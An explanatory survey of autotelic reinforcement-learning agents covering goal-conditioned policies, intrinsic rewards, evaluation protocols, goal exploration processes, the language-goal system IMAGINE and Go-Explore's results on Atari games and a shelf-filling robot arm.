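# Agents That Set Their Own Goals, Tested on Rewards Set by Others

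## What it means for an agent to set its own goals, and how it is tested

An autotelic agent is a computer program, sometimes controlling a robot, that chooses its own goals and learns by pursuing them, with no reward from outside. The word joins the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the term for systems that had grown out of developmental robotics, which models machines on the way children learn, and reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error.

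A program that learned one task usually does that task and little else, so engineers start again with each new one. Agents that set their own goals are of practical interest largely because they have already explored and practised on their own, and so might need less training for a new task, or none. This raises the questions of how well self-directed exploration serves goals the agent never trained for, and whether it amounts to an information drive, meaning a tendency to seek information that persists whatever goal people give the agent.

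### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some *state*. For a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, the state might be the arm's joint angles and the positions of a drawer and a kettle. The agent takes an *action*, such as a small turn of the elbow, and a new state follows. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action based on the state, and is now usually a neural network. A *reward function* assigns a number to each change of state, such as 1 when the drawer opens and 0 otherwise. After a set number of steps, the *episode* ends and the arm returns to its starting position.

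Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. The total is $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is normally a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at the eleventh step adds about 0.35. The agent ordinarily receives only the rewards for what it does and has no access to the function that produces them. This is a serious handicap when rewards are rare. An untrained arm can move randomly for thousands of episodes without opening the drawer, and until it does, training has no reward with which to improve the policy.

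### External and intrinsic rewards

An *external reward* is a score that people or the environment define, while an *intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own experience. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that an intrinsic reward use only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment. For example, the agent might score each step by how badly it predicted the result, or by how seldom it has visited the new state. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) distinguishes between adding an intrinsic reward to the external reward as a bonus and using it as the only reward. A period of learning is self-directed throughout only if the intrinsic reward is the only reward.

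A reward is called intrinsic because of where it is computed, regardless of who designed it. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a model by Singh, Barto and colleagues in which the environment has an external part, which contains the task, and an internal part, which computes the reward from past interactions. Programmers write the internal part too, so a formula that rewards surprise is their guess about which experiences will be useful.

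### Goals, and who supplies them

Colas and colleagues define a *goal* as a pair $(z_g, R_g)$. The first element is a compact description of the goal, such as a target position for the drawer. The second is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has reached it. A common choice is

$$R_g(s) = 1 \text{ if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \varepsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $\varphi$ picks out the relevant features of the state $s$, $D$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. The description can also be an image or a sentence. The *goal space* is the set of goals that the agent can represent and choose from.

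A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input alongside the state, so one network behaves differently for different goals. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that should earn a reward for turning on the oven when the goal is to prepare food, and a penalty when the goal is to leave the house safe for a weekend away.

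An autotelic agent uses these pieces in a loop. It observes the starting state, draws a goal from its goal space, acts under the goal-conditioned policy, stores what happened, scores the result with $R_g$ and updates the policy. It can also learn from a failed attempt by relabelling it with the goal it did achieve, which is called hindsight learning. If the agent tried to open the drawer by 20 centimetres and managed 5, it can count the attempt as a success at the goal "5 centimetres". Some agents also adjust which goals they draw, for instance by favouring those on which they are improving fastest.

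Colas and colleagues list four parts of this loop that an agent could learn for itself: how to represent goals, which goals are in the space, which to pick next, and how to tell that it has reached one. They call any system that picks its own goals autotelic, even if engineers fixed the other three parts. They note that Agent57, which selects its own mixture of intrinsic and external reward at the start of each episode, becomes autotelic if the selection mechanism is counted as part of the agent. The label alone therefore shows little about how much an agent learned for itself. If engineers build a goal space out of drawer positions and a robot arm later opens drawers on request, a good part of the credit belongs to the engineers.

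### Being curious and being autotelic

Some agents with an intrinsic reward have no goals. Colas and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based motivation, which concerns prediction, from competence-based motivation, which concerns control. Agents with knowledge-based motivation are usually called "curious".

In the drawer example, a curious agent earns reward while the drawer is new or hard to predict. Once it predicts the drawer well, the reward stops, whether or not the agent can open the drawer on demand. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, point out that with enough experience such rewards fall to zero everywhere, at which point any behaviour is optimal. Their remedy is to reset the agent's counts of what it has seen at random moments. An autotelic agent instead picks a goal, such as "drawer open by 20 centimetres", tries to reach it, and checks whether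 it succeeded. It earns the same reward for the hundredth success as for the first, and it ends up with a policy that people can direct by naming a goal.

A curious agent's reward can be an explicit estimate of *information gain*, the amount by which an observation should reduce uncertainty about the environment. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes such an agent, Plan2Explore, which seeks out situations where several learned predictors disagree. An autotelic agent may gain information only as a by-product of practice. But even in Plan2Explore, the task reward replaces the novelty reward when the test begins, so wide exploration beforehand is poor evidence of a drive to explore that would persist once the agent has a task.

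### The two-stage experiment

Most experiments on these agents begin with a *self-directed phase*, in which the agent explores or practises without the reward used in the later test. The experimenters then set an external task and measure performance. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turned this design into a standard benchmark with three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm) and four tasks for each. Agents explore for up to 2 million steps on intrinsic reward alone, then train for 100,000 steps on the external reward.

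The self-directed phase has to be free of hints about the task, which is easy to get wrong. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, warn that some supposedly unsupervised methods used signals marking the end of an episode, which in common environments correlate with the later task. Results dropped sharply without these signals. For example, if an episode ends whenever a walker falls over, the signal already carries information about standing up.

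Colas and colleagues reasonably regard performance on later tasks as only a proxy, because children do not acquire skills with any particular future task in mind, and test goals reflect what the experimenter finds relevant. The tests could therefore miss much of what an agent has learned. Still, different laboratories can compare results from an external test.

### Four forms of the external test

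The easiest test for the experimenter to run is a *zero-shot test with a goal shown*. The agent receives, say, an image of the open drawer and must reproduce that state with no practice on the task. The informative controls are an agent that took random actions during the self-directed phase and then learned from them in the same way, and an agent that trained on the external goals. An untrained network is too weak to be a useful control. The test only suits tasks that have a target, which excludes tasks like "run as fast as you can".

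A *zero-shot test with a reward function given* is more general than a goal-reaching test, because reaching a goal is the special case of a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Touati and colleagues require the agent to produce a good policy immediately, by elementary computation. They compare it with a conventional learner that trains on the same stored data with the rewards included. With a good dataset, their best method reached 85% of the conventional learner's performance. Because both learners have the same data, this figure measures how well the method uses it. Evaluating the exploration requires a separate comparison across datasets.

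Researchers disagree about what "zero-shot" permits. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, exclude both planning and further training. Plan2Explore would not meet that definition, because it trains a new policy when it receives the reward function. Sekar and colleagues still call it zero-shot because this training happens inside a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from actions, and the agent has no further contact with the environment. Both definitions assume that someone can tell the agent what the reward is. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, objects that this is often impossible in practice, for example when the reward is a user's live feedback, so the agent must find the reward by acting.

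*Few-shot adaptation* allows a small number of attempts at the new task. In this version, Plan2Explore had 1,000 episodes of exploration followed by 100 to 150 with the reward. Training from scratch with the same number of attempts becomes a proper control, alongside random exploration and full training on the task. Few-shot tests can also withhold the goal. Pappalardo (2026) argues in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* that goal-conditioned policies are then unsuitable because they need a goal as input.

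*Fine-tuning* is further training on the external reward over a longer period than few-shot adaptation, though the boundary between the two is loose. Laskin and colleagues call 100,000 steps fine-tuning, while Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, call 500,000 steps few-shot. Given enough steps, an agent that starts from scratch may well catch up, so a single score at the end can hide the benefit of the preparation. It helps to also report how many steps the preparation saved.

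### How the choice of control changes the verdict

Suppose an autotelic robot arm spends 1,000,000 steps in the kitchen pursuing goals it sets itself, then trains for 50,000 steps on a reward for opening the drawer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Agent | Steps before the task | Steps on the drawer reward | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autotelic | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 60 |
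| From scratch | 0 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Random exploration | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 55 |
| Trained on the drawer throughout | 0 | 1,050,000 | 95 |

The autotelic arm had six times as many successes as the agent trained from scratch. It had only 5 more than random exploration, a gap that chance could easily produce in 100 attempts. Nearly all the benefit came from spending a million steps in the kitchen, and choosing goals added little or nothing. The agent that trained on the drawer throughout did far better than either the autotelic arm or random exploration.

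"The same budget" is ambiguous too. The agent trained from scratch had the same number of steps on the task, but only about a twentieth of the steps overall. Suppose it would have reached 60 successes after 300,000 steps. For one task, the self-directed phase would then be a waste, since the prepared agent needed 1,050,000 steps in total. The phase saves steps only if it is reused across enough tasks. If every new task takes 50,000 steps with preparation and 300,000 without, the two approaches use the same total number of steps after four tasks, and preparation uses fewer from the fifth onward.

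Real results show the same pattern. Keller and colleagues let a curious agent explore Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, for 5 million steps. After 500,000 steps of training on the game's reward, it scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9. But the agent trained from scratch reached 15.8 after about 3.1 million steps, fewer than the 5 million the curious agent had spent exploring.

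Random actions can even work better than exploration methods. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) compared eight exploration methods with random actions on a robot arm that had to reach for targets. Random actions gave the best data, because they kept the hand near its start while the exploration methods drove the arm far from the workspace.

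The meaning of a comparison with an agent trained on an external reward depends on which reward was used. If that agent was trained on the test's reward, its score shows roughly what full training can achieve. If it was trained on a different reward, the comparison shows whether self-directed learning transfers better than ordinary learning, and here the evidence is more favourable to self-directed learning. Sekar and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested it on running backward and two kinds of flip. It did about as well as random exploration, and Plan2Explore beat it on all three tasks.

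### What carries over to the external task

A good score doesn't show what the agent kept from the self-directed phase. It might be data, or a world model that summarises the data. Yarats and colleagues test the data alone by keeping only the record of states and actions, labelling it with the new reward, and training a fresh policy on it. Keller and colleagues keep the world model and the stored experience but reset the policy. In experiments like these, the agent's earlier behaviour affects the result only through the experience it collected.

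The agent might instead learn *skills*, which Colas and colleagues define as goals together with the policy for reaching them. A robot arm that can already open a drawer only needs to be given that goal. Skills therefore make it possible to test the agent zero-shot by showing it a goal, but they help least when the task falls outside the goal space.

Or the agent might carry over a *tendency to explore*. Parisi and colleagues trained an agent across many environments to look for rare changes, so it learned, for example, to pick up keys. In a new environment, they froze this exploration policy and added its preferences to those of a new task policy. At first the agent follows the old preferences and picks up the key, which helps it find the reward behind the door sooner. Pappalardo's agent carries over a more flexible policy, which learned to search over several episodes and use what it found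 in the earlier ones.

A tendency to explore is the closest of these to an information drive, but it can exist only to help the agent do the task. In Parisi and colleagues' system, the exploratory preferences stay fixed while the task preferences grow with each reward, until the task preferences determine what the agent does.

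## Robots that choose what to practise: goal exploration processes and IMAGINE

A robot that can set itself any goal still has to decide which goals to practise. In a room full of objects, some are easy to move, some need a tool and some cannot be moved. Researchers in developmental robotics, many of them at the French institute Inria, developed *intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes* (IMGEPs) for this problem. An IMGEP attempts one self-chosen goal after another and records everything that happens along the way. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2022), Forestier, Portelas and colleagues formalised the method and tested it on tool use. IMAGINE, a system from 2020, extended it to goals expressed in language. Both are now older work, but later agents still use many of their parts.

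### The goal exploration loop

For example, a simulated robot arm can pick up a magnetic stick and use it to drag a toy. One round of the loop goes as follows.

1. The agent picks a goal $g$, such as a point where the tip of the stick should end up.
2. It searches its memory for the past movement that came closest to this goal from a similar starting situation, and alters that movement slightly.
3. It performs the movement and records the trajectory $\tau$, meaning everything that the arm and the objects did.
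4. It scores the attempt with $f_g(\tau) = -\lVert g - o(\tau) \rVert$, where $o(\tau)$ is the point that the stick actually reached. A perfect attempt scores 0, and a miss by 0.3 scores −0.3.
5. It stores the movement together with its effect on every object, so that it can later score the same attempt against any other goal.
6. It updates its estimate of how fast it is improving and chooses the next goal.

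Because the robot stores the effects of its movements, it can learn in hindsight about one object while pursuing a goal for another. If the arm misses its target with the stick but knocks the toy to the left, the robot can use that movement as a starting point for the goal "toy to the left".

The memory can be a plain list of movements and outcomes, as it was for Forestier and colleagues, or a neural network. Learning with a list takes little computing power and relatively little data. Their real robot learned from 20,000 attempts using a Raspberry Pi 3, a hobbyist's computer, while deep reinforcement learning often needs millions of steps. But stored movements adapt poorly to new situations.

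### Learning progress

To choose what to practise, the agent can measure its *learning progress*, which is how fast its success on a goal is changing. Forestier and colleagues compute it as

$$r = f_g(\tau) - f_g(\tau'),$$

where $\tau$ is the latest attempt at goal $g$ and $\tau'$ is the earlier attempt whose goal and starting situation were most similar. The agent keeps a running average of $r$ for each object. Here is an invented example with four objects.

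| Object | Earlier miss | Latest miss | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hand, already mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Stick, still improving | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Toy that is out of reach | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cat that wanders at random | varies | varies | about 0 on average |

An agent that chooses goals by learning progress avoids both the goals it has mastered and the ones it cannot achieve, because its performance on them doesn't change. If it instead practised whatever it did worst, it would keep trying for the toy that is out of reach, and if it practised whatever it did best, it would keep waving its hand.

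In the simulated experiments, the agent picked an object at random 20% of the time and otherwise picked in proportion to average progress. With the numbers above, the stick would get 85% of the attempts and each of the others 5%. Once the agent had mastered the stick, its progress there would fall to zero and its attempts would go elsewhere.

The measure has two weaknesses. An object that the agent has never managed to move shows zero progress, just like one that is impossible to move, so the agent has to discover by accident that it can move it. A skill that is getting worse shows negative progress, so the agent neglects it just when it needs practice. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) addressed this forgetting by using the absolute value of progress, which sends the agent back to goals it is getting worse at. It also trained one neural network for all goals instead of keeping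 a list of movements.

Learning progress is a poor candidate for an information drive because it rewards gains in control, disappears once the agent has mastered a skill, and affects only what the agent practises. When someone else sets the goal, Forestier and colleagues' agent repeats its best stored movement unchanged.

### Learning to use tools

Forestier and colleagues ran their agents in three environments. In the first, a simulated arm had two sticks, one magnetic and one with Velcro, and toys that only the matching stick could drag. The second was a Minecraft scene where the agent had to avoid water holes, fetch a pickaxe, break diamond blocks and push a cart along a track. The third used a physical robot, a humanoid torso whose left arm could reach two joysticks. The right joystick steered a toy robot that could push a ball, and the ball set off lights and sounds. All three environments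 also had distractors, such as a simulated cat and dog that wandered at random.

The engineers supplied a perception system that tracked every object, and gave each object its own goal space, made up of the positions or paths it might take. They also chose the distance measure and wrote a rule that alters a movement only from the point where the target object starts to move. With this rule, the simulated arm eventually moved the magnetic stick in 95% of the attempts aimed at it. With random changes to the whole movement, it did so in 7%, because it usually missed the stick. The agents had to find out for themselves which objects they could move, and that some objects can move others.

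The table compares six ways of choosing what to do. It gives the median share of an object's possible positions that the agents reached, except for the cart, where it gives the number of different final positions.

| Choice of goals | Magnetic stick | Pickaxe | Cart | Right joystick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movements) | 0% | 6% | 0 | 0.9% |
| Always the object the engineers care about | 0% | 7% | 0 | 0.4% |
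| One goal covering all objects at once | 11% | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| A random object each time | 36% | 35% | 162 | 11% |
| Object chosen by learning progress | 61% | 45% | 360 | 18% |
| Sequence of objects planned by engineers | 67% | 51% | 787 | 17% |

The engineers cared about one object in each environment: the magnetic toy, the cart or the ball. Agents that practised only with that object never learned to move the toy or the cart. In the drawer example, the arm that trained on the drawer throughout did best, but it could find the drawer by chance. Here that chance was negligible, as random policies never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes. Practising one skill gave agents a chance to discover the next. Agents that practised moving around found the pickaxe about 10% of the time, practice with the pickaxe broke blocks in about 1% of attempts, and practice with the blocks led to the cart in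 about 8%. Random movements were competitive only for controlling the robot's own hand, which required no tool.

Most of the benefit came from having a separate goal space for each object, which the engineers supplied. Even agents that picked objects at random did far better than those with a single combined goal space. Choosing objects by learning progress helped further, but much of that gain came from ignoring distractors, the objects the agent couldn't control. These made up ten of the simulated arm's 15 objects, so an agent choosing at random spent two thirds of its goals on them. When Forestier and colleagues removed the distractors, agents choosing at random explored about as well as those using learning progress.

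The advantage also took a large experiment to detect. In the first version of the paper, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) ran three trials of 5,000 attempts per method on the real robot and found similar results for random choice and learning progress. The 2022 version had 16 runs of random choice and 23 of learning progress, each with 20,000 attempts. In these runs, learning progress did better on both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound.

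After training, Forestier and colleagues tested how well the Minecraft agents could reach goals on request, using 1,000 target positions for the cart and 800 for the pickaxe. The median agent reached 11% of the cart targets if it had chosen objects by learning progress, 9% if it had chosen them at random, 17% if it had followed the engineers' sequence and 0% if it had practised only with the cart. The difference between 11% and 9% could be due to chance. For the pickaxe, the median agent reached 45% of the targets with learning progress and 40% with random choice, a statistically significant difference. Many of the pickaxe targets were impossible to reach.

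### IMAGINE: goals made out of words

A goal space of object positions cannot express a goal like "grow any plant", which many different final states would satisfy. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built IMAGINE to learn such goals from descriptions. IMAGINE controls a hand in Playground, a flat simulated world. The hand can move, grasp objects, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water, or plants by bringing them water, the only supply that works on them. Each scene has three objects drawn from 32 types.

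The descriptions come from a *social partner*, a scripted program that stands in for a parent. At the end of each episode, the partner produces every sentence from a fixed training set that is true of the result, such as "you grasp red cat". The agent removes "you" and adds "grasp red cat" to its list of goals. It also trains a classifier to judge whether a sentence fits a situation, treating the partner's sentences as true and any known sentences the partner left out as false. The classifier provides the reward for training a goal-conditioned policy, so the partner never has to give instructions or rewards.

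The agent invents new goals by swapping words. If it has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which nobody has described to it. This rule can produce 136 new sentences from the training set, of which 56 are achievable. The rest are nonsense like "go bottom top" or impossible like "grow red lamp". Once imagination is switched on, the agent draws half its goals from the sentences it has heard and half from those it has invented.

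### Results on goals the partner never described

Colas and colleagues withheld 64 of the 256 achievable goals in Playground's grammar from the partner's descriptions. The withheld goals required five kinds of generalisation. Agents succeeded 95% of the time in new scenes on the goals that the partner described. On the withheld goals, they succeeded 76% of the time with imagination and 51% without it.

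| What is new about the goal | Example | Number of goals | Success before practising imagined goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour and an object never paired before | grasp red tree | 4 | High |
| An action and a category never paired before | grasp any animal | 4 | High |
| An action and an object never paired before | grasp any fly | 4 | High |
| A word never heard before | grasp any flower | 8 | Poor |
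| An action that works differently on the new objects | grow any plant | 44 | Half at best |

Imagining goals helped the agents learn to grow plants, even though their partner had never mentioned growing one. At first, the agents treated plants like animals and brought them food or water equally often, so they could succeed at most half the time. Once they began to set themselves plant goals, their own classifier rewarded them only when they brought water, and the policy gradually shifted towards water.

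Plants make up 44 of the 64 withheld goals, so they must account for most of the rise from 51% to 76%. Agents were already good at the 12 goals that recombined familiar words, and they could not imagine goals about flowers because they did not know the word "flower". The headline result is therefore mainly evidence about one rule of Playground, that plants need water. A test set with fewer plant goals would have shown a smaller gain.

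The quality of the invented goals mattered too. Inventing goals by swapping words worked about as well as using a perfect list of the withheld goals. But when Colas and colleagues added random strings of words, doubling the number of useless goals, the improvement over agents without imagination was no longer statistically significant. IMAGINE had no way to filter out hopeless goals, and Colas and colleagues suggested using learning progress to do so.

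The gain from imagination also depended on the network's design. The policy processed each object separately with the same weights, which makes it easy to apply a skill to a new object. Agents using an ordinary network that took in the whole scene at once succeeded on only 15% of the withheld goals with imagination and 17% without it.

When the partner gave descriptions in only a random 10% of episodes, imaginative agents performed as well as agents without imagination that heard descriptions after every episode. Imaginative agents did better when the partner was present for only the first 10% of training.

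### How external were these tests?

In both projects, the experimenters picked the test goals from the space in which the agents had practised. The Minecraft agents practised moving the cart to chosen positions and were then tested on the same task. This is a fair test of whether an agent mastered its goal space, but it cannot show whether that space suits anyone's purposes.

IMAGINE's test is less demanding than it looks. The partner never described the 64 test goals, but an agent that imagined goals by swapping words could produce 56 of them and practise them in advance. The partner also arranged each scene to suit the agent's chosen goal. If the agent chose "grow red cactus", the partner put a red cactus and some water in the scene, so the agent didn't have to find water but still had to learn what to do with it.

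Colas and colleagues found better evidence of generalisation when they blocked about half of the goals that the agent would have imagined. On plant goals, agents did about as well on the blocked goals as on those they had imagined, so practice on some plants carried over to others. They also did better on both than agents without imagination. However, the blocked goals were similar to the practised ones, and no test used instructions outside the grammar, such as "put the cat to the left of the dog", which would have meant nothing to the agent.

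Other projects used tasks with their own rewards. *GEP-PG* (2018) first ran a goal exploration process, then passed the recorded experience to DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Cédric Colas's doctoral thesis, *Towards Vygotskian Autotelic Agents*, presents this as a way to solve external tasks in which rewards are hard to find. These tasks need not belong to the agent's goal space. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar step for language goals, in which agents would explore text-based games freely and then be tested on the tasks of existing benchmarks. The paper outlines a research programme and reports no experiments.

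### What later work changed

Later, several groups trained agents to learn their goal spaces from camera images, so that engineers no longer had to list the objects or track their positions. Goal exploration also spread beyond robotics. In one chemistry project that Forestier and colleagues describe, the algorithm varied the ingredients of oil droplets to find new ways for them to move through water.

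The largest change for language goals was the arrival of pretrained language models. IMAGINE's designers had deliberately avoided them because they wanted an agent to start without knowledge of language, as a child does. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) presented LMA3, which uses a language model to help generate goals in a text-based cooking game. LMA3 needed no predefined goal representations or reward functions, and a run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240. OMNI, another later system, measures learning progress over large sets of language goals and uses a language model to identify which goals are interesting.

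These systems use the language model as a stand-in for human interests, as IMAGINE used a scripted partner in place of a parent. The language model is an imperfect substitute. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared language models with people in a controlled task where the learner sets its own goals, and found that the models choose goals differently.

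## Go-Explore: returning to known states and exploring from them

Forestier and colleagues' robots stored movements and altered them, whereas Go-Explore stores the situations it has reached. It returns to one of these, tries something new from there and stores whatever it finds. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Go-Explore*, a paper from Uber's AI laboratory about two Atari games that other learning programs played badly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of hazards and locked doors, and may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. Pitfall scatters 32 rewards over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so ordinary agents learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

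### Detachment and derailment

At the time, the usual remedy for rare rewards was a curiosity reward for reaching new states. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that it fell short for two main reasons.

*Detachment* means losing track of a promising place to explore from. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and earns a reward for each new place. It explores half of the west maze, wanders into the east maze and explores all of that. Half of the west maze is still new, but the agent has already used up the rewards along the path to it and its network has probably forgotten the way, so nothing draws it back.

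*Derailment* happens when the random actions an agent takes to explore prevent it from returning to a promising place. If the route takes 100 correct actions and any mistake makes the attempt fail, an agent that makes a mistake 5% of the time will arrive in about 0.6% of attempts. With less randomness it would arrive more often, but it would hardly explore once it got there.

### How the algorithm works

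Go-Explore separates returning to a known state from exploring onward from it. It keeps an *archive* of *cells*, which are groups of similar states. For each cell, the archive holds one state, the actions that led to it and a count of visits. At first the archive contains only the start of the game.

Each round begins with the choice of a cell. In the basic version, the probability of choosing a cell is proportional to

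$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}} + 1}},$$

where $C_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of exploration rounds that have visited it. A cell seen in 3 rounds has a weight of 0.5 and a cell seen in 99 rounds has a weight of 0.1, so the agent is five times as likely to pick the first. The weight never reaches zero, so the agent never abandons a cell for good.

The agent then returns to the cell. The quickest way is to load a saved copy of the simulator. This takes no actions, so the agent can't fail on the way. Alternatively, the agent can travel there using a goal-conditioned policy.

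From the cell, the agent takes 100 random actions. It repeats its previous action 95% of the time, so it moves in a consistent direction. It adds every new cell it reaches to the archive. If it reaches a known cell by a route that scores higher or is shorter, the new route and state replace the old ones.

This exploration phase produces recordings of actions, which work only if the game unfolds identically every time. At each step, the standard Atari test has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, *robustification*, which trains a neural network with the recordings as demonstrations. Training starts near the end of a recording and continues until the network scores at least as well as the recording did from that point. The starting point then moves earlier, until the network can play the whole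 game from the screen image, without the archive.

Loading saved states was controversial, and it can also preserve lucky outcomes. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road. By saving its position after every lucky step, the robot could find a way straight through the traffic, and this shorter route would replace the safe one over a bridge. There may be no policy that can repeat that crossing. An agent that has to travel back to each cell under changing conditions is less likely to make this mistake.

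### Turning frames into cells

The definition of a cell determines what counts as new. If every frame is its own cell, the archive becomes unmanageable, and if all frames share one cell, the agent never discovers anything. The 2019 version shrank each frame to an 11-by-8-pixel greyscale image with eight shades, and assigned frames that became identical to the same cell. The researchers found these settings by trying many combinations.

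The 2021 version chooses the settings automatically. At regular intervals, it tries different widths, heights and numbers of shades on a sample of recent frames, and keeps the combination that maximises

$$O = \frac{H_n}{L}, \qquad H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i \log p_i}{\log n}, \qquad L = \sqrt{\left|\frac{n}{T} - 1\right| + 1}.$$

$n$ is the number of cells that the settings produce, $p_i$ is the share of frames in cell $i$, and $T$ is a target number of cells. $H_n$ is 1 when the frames are spread evenly across the cells and falls towards 0 as they concentrate in one cell. $L$ is 1 when $n = T$ and grows as $n$ moves away from $T$.

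For example, with a target of 100 cells, settings that spread the frames evenly over 100 cells score 1. An even spread over 400 cells scores 0.5, because that is too many cells. If one of 100 cells holds 90% of the frames, the score is about 0.17. The formula rewards an even spread over a suitable number of cells and doesn't use the game's score or rules. It also doesn't measure whether the frames it separates differ in an important way, so a change in the scenery can count as much as a new room.

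The other approach is to let designers pick the features. For Pitfall, they defined a cell by the room and the character's rough position in it. For Montezuma's Revenge, they added the level, the keys the character was holding and where it had found them. Small hand-written programs read these features off the screen.

The Montezuma's Revenge version also changed how the agent selected cells. It gave extra weight to cells with unvisited neighbours and to the cell with the most keys at each location, and divided a cell's weight by ten for every level it was behind the furthest one reached. Once the agent had reached level 3, the weight of a cell on level 1 was divided by 100.

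### Scores on the two games

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, shrunken frames | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, designers' features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, designers' features, returning by policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

These results were a large advance in 2021. Using shrunken frames, Go-Explore also beat the average human on nine other Atari games that were hard to explore or that algorithms had not yet mastered. Using the designers' features, it beat the human world record of 1.2 million points on Montezuma's Revenge and came close to the maximum score of 112,000 on Pitfall.

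The designers' knowledge multiplied the score by about 40 on Montezuma's Revenge and by about 15 on Pitfall. The improvement on Montezuma's Revenge came from both the cells and the special selection weights, but the weights didn't help on Pitfall, so the improvement there came from the cells.

The policy-based agent did much worse than the agent that loaded saved states, but its task was harder because it had to play its way back to every cell while the game randomly repeated its actions. On Montezuma's Revenge, its episodes also ended at the first lost life, because a software bug would otherwise have blocked its progress.

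### A robot arm that fills shelves

Ecoffet and colleagues also tried Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. Go-Explore found a way to do this for every shelf within 20 million frames. After robustification, 198 of 200 policies did it reliably.

For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with a curiosity reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for entering a cell, where $n$ is the number of episodes in which it had reached that cell. It used the same cells as Go-Explore and ran for 2 billion frames, 100 times as long as Go-Explore's exploration phase, but never earned the task reward. An agent with no curiosity reward didn't earn it in 1 billion frames either.

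Derailment seems to be a large part of the reason. In all 20 of the curious agent's runs examined, the arm discovered how to touch the object with both fingers of its gripper, as lifting it requires. But in 18 of them, it did so at most a tenth as often as it touched the object with one finger, even though two-finger contact earned a larger curiosity reward. The agent had evidently found a promising state but could not reliably return to it. Still, the curious agent had no saved states to load, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of keeping an archive from the benefit of loading saved states.

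### Where the external goal enters

In the plain Atari version of Go-Explore, the game's score affects which state the archive keeps for each cell, although the basic rule for choosing cells to explore from uses only counts. Suppose that picking up a key earns points, and that the key is too small to show up in a shrunken frame. Visits with and without the key then fall into the same cell. The archive keeps the visit with the key because it scored higher, so later exploration from that cell starts with a key that opens doors. Running the same search with an archive that ignored the score would show how much the score affects exploration.

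The final policy depends much more on the score. Robustification started from the highest-scoring recordings and trained the policy on the game's rewards for 10 billion frames or more. On Montezuma's Revenge, exploration runs averaged 24,758 points, while the final policies averaged 43,791. Part of this increase came from giving each policy recordings from ten exploration runs, so it could learn from the best, and part came from further training on the score.

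In the robot task, the cells recorded whether the object was on the target shelf. This feature could not have guided the arm to its first success, because until then it had the same value in every cell. The features that recorded the gripper's position and whether it was touching or grasping the object were more helpful. The cells also included the door and latch, but only when the target shelf had a door. The arm found its first success without any reward, but people who knew the task had chosen which changes counted as new.

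These agents also never faced a new task, since exploration, recordings and final training all used the same game or the same shelf. The scores are good evidence that Go-Explore finds rare rewards, but they don't show whether its archive would help with other goals. One hint that it might is that, in Pitfall, the version with designers' features visited all 255 rooms, though they contained only 32 rewards.

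### Exploring with a learned policy

The policy-based version is closer to an autotelic agent because it learns to reach the cells it selects. Distant cells proved too difficult to aim for directly, so the agent follows the stored route one cell at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for each cell along the way and 3 for the last. Even while exploring, it also receives external reward from the game, limited to between −2 and 2 per step.

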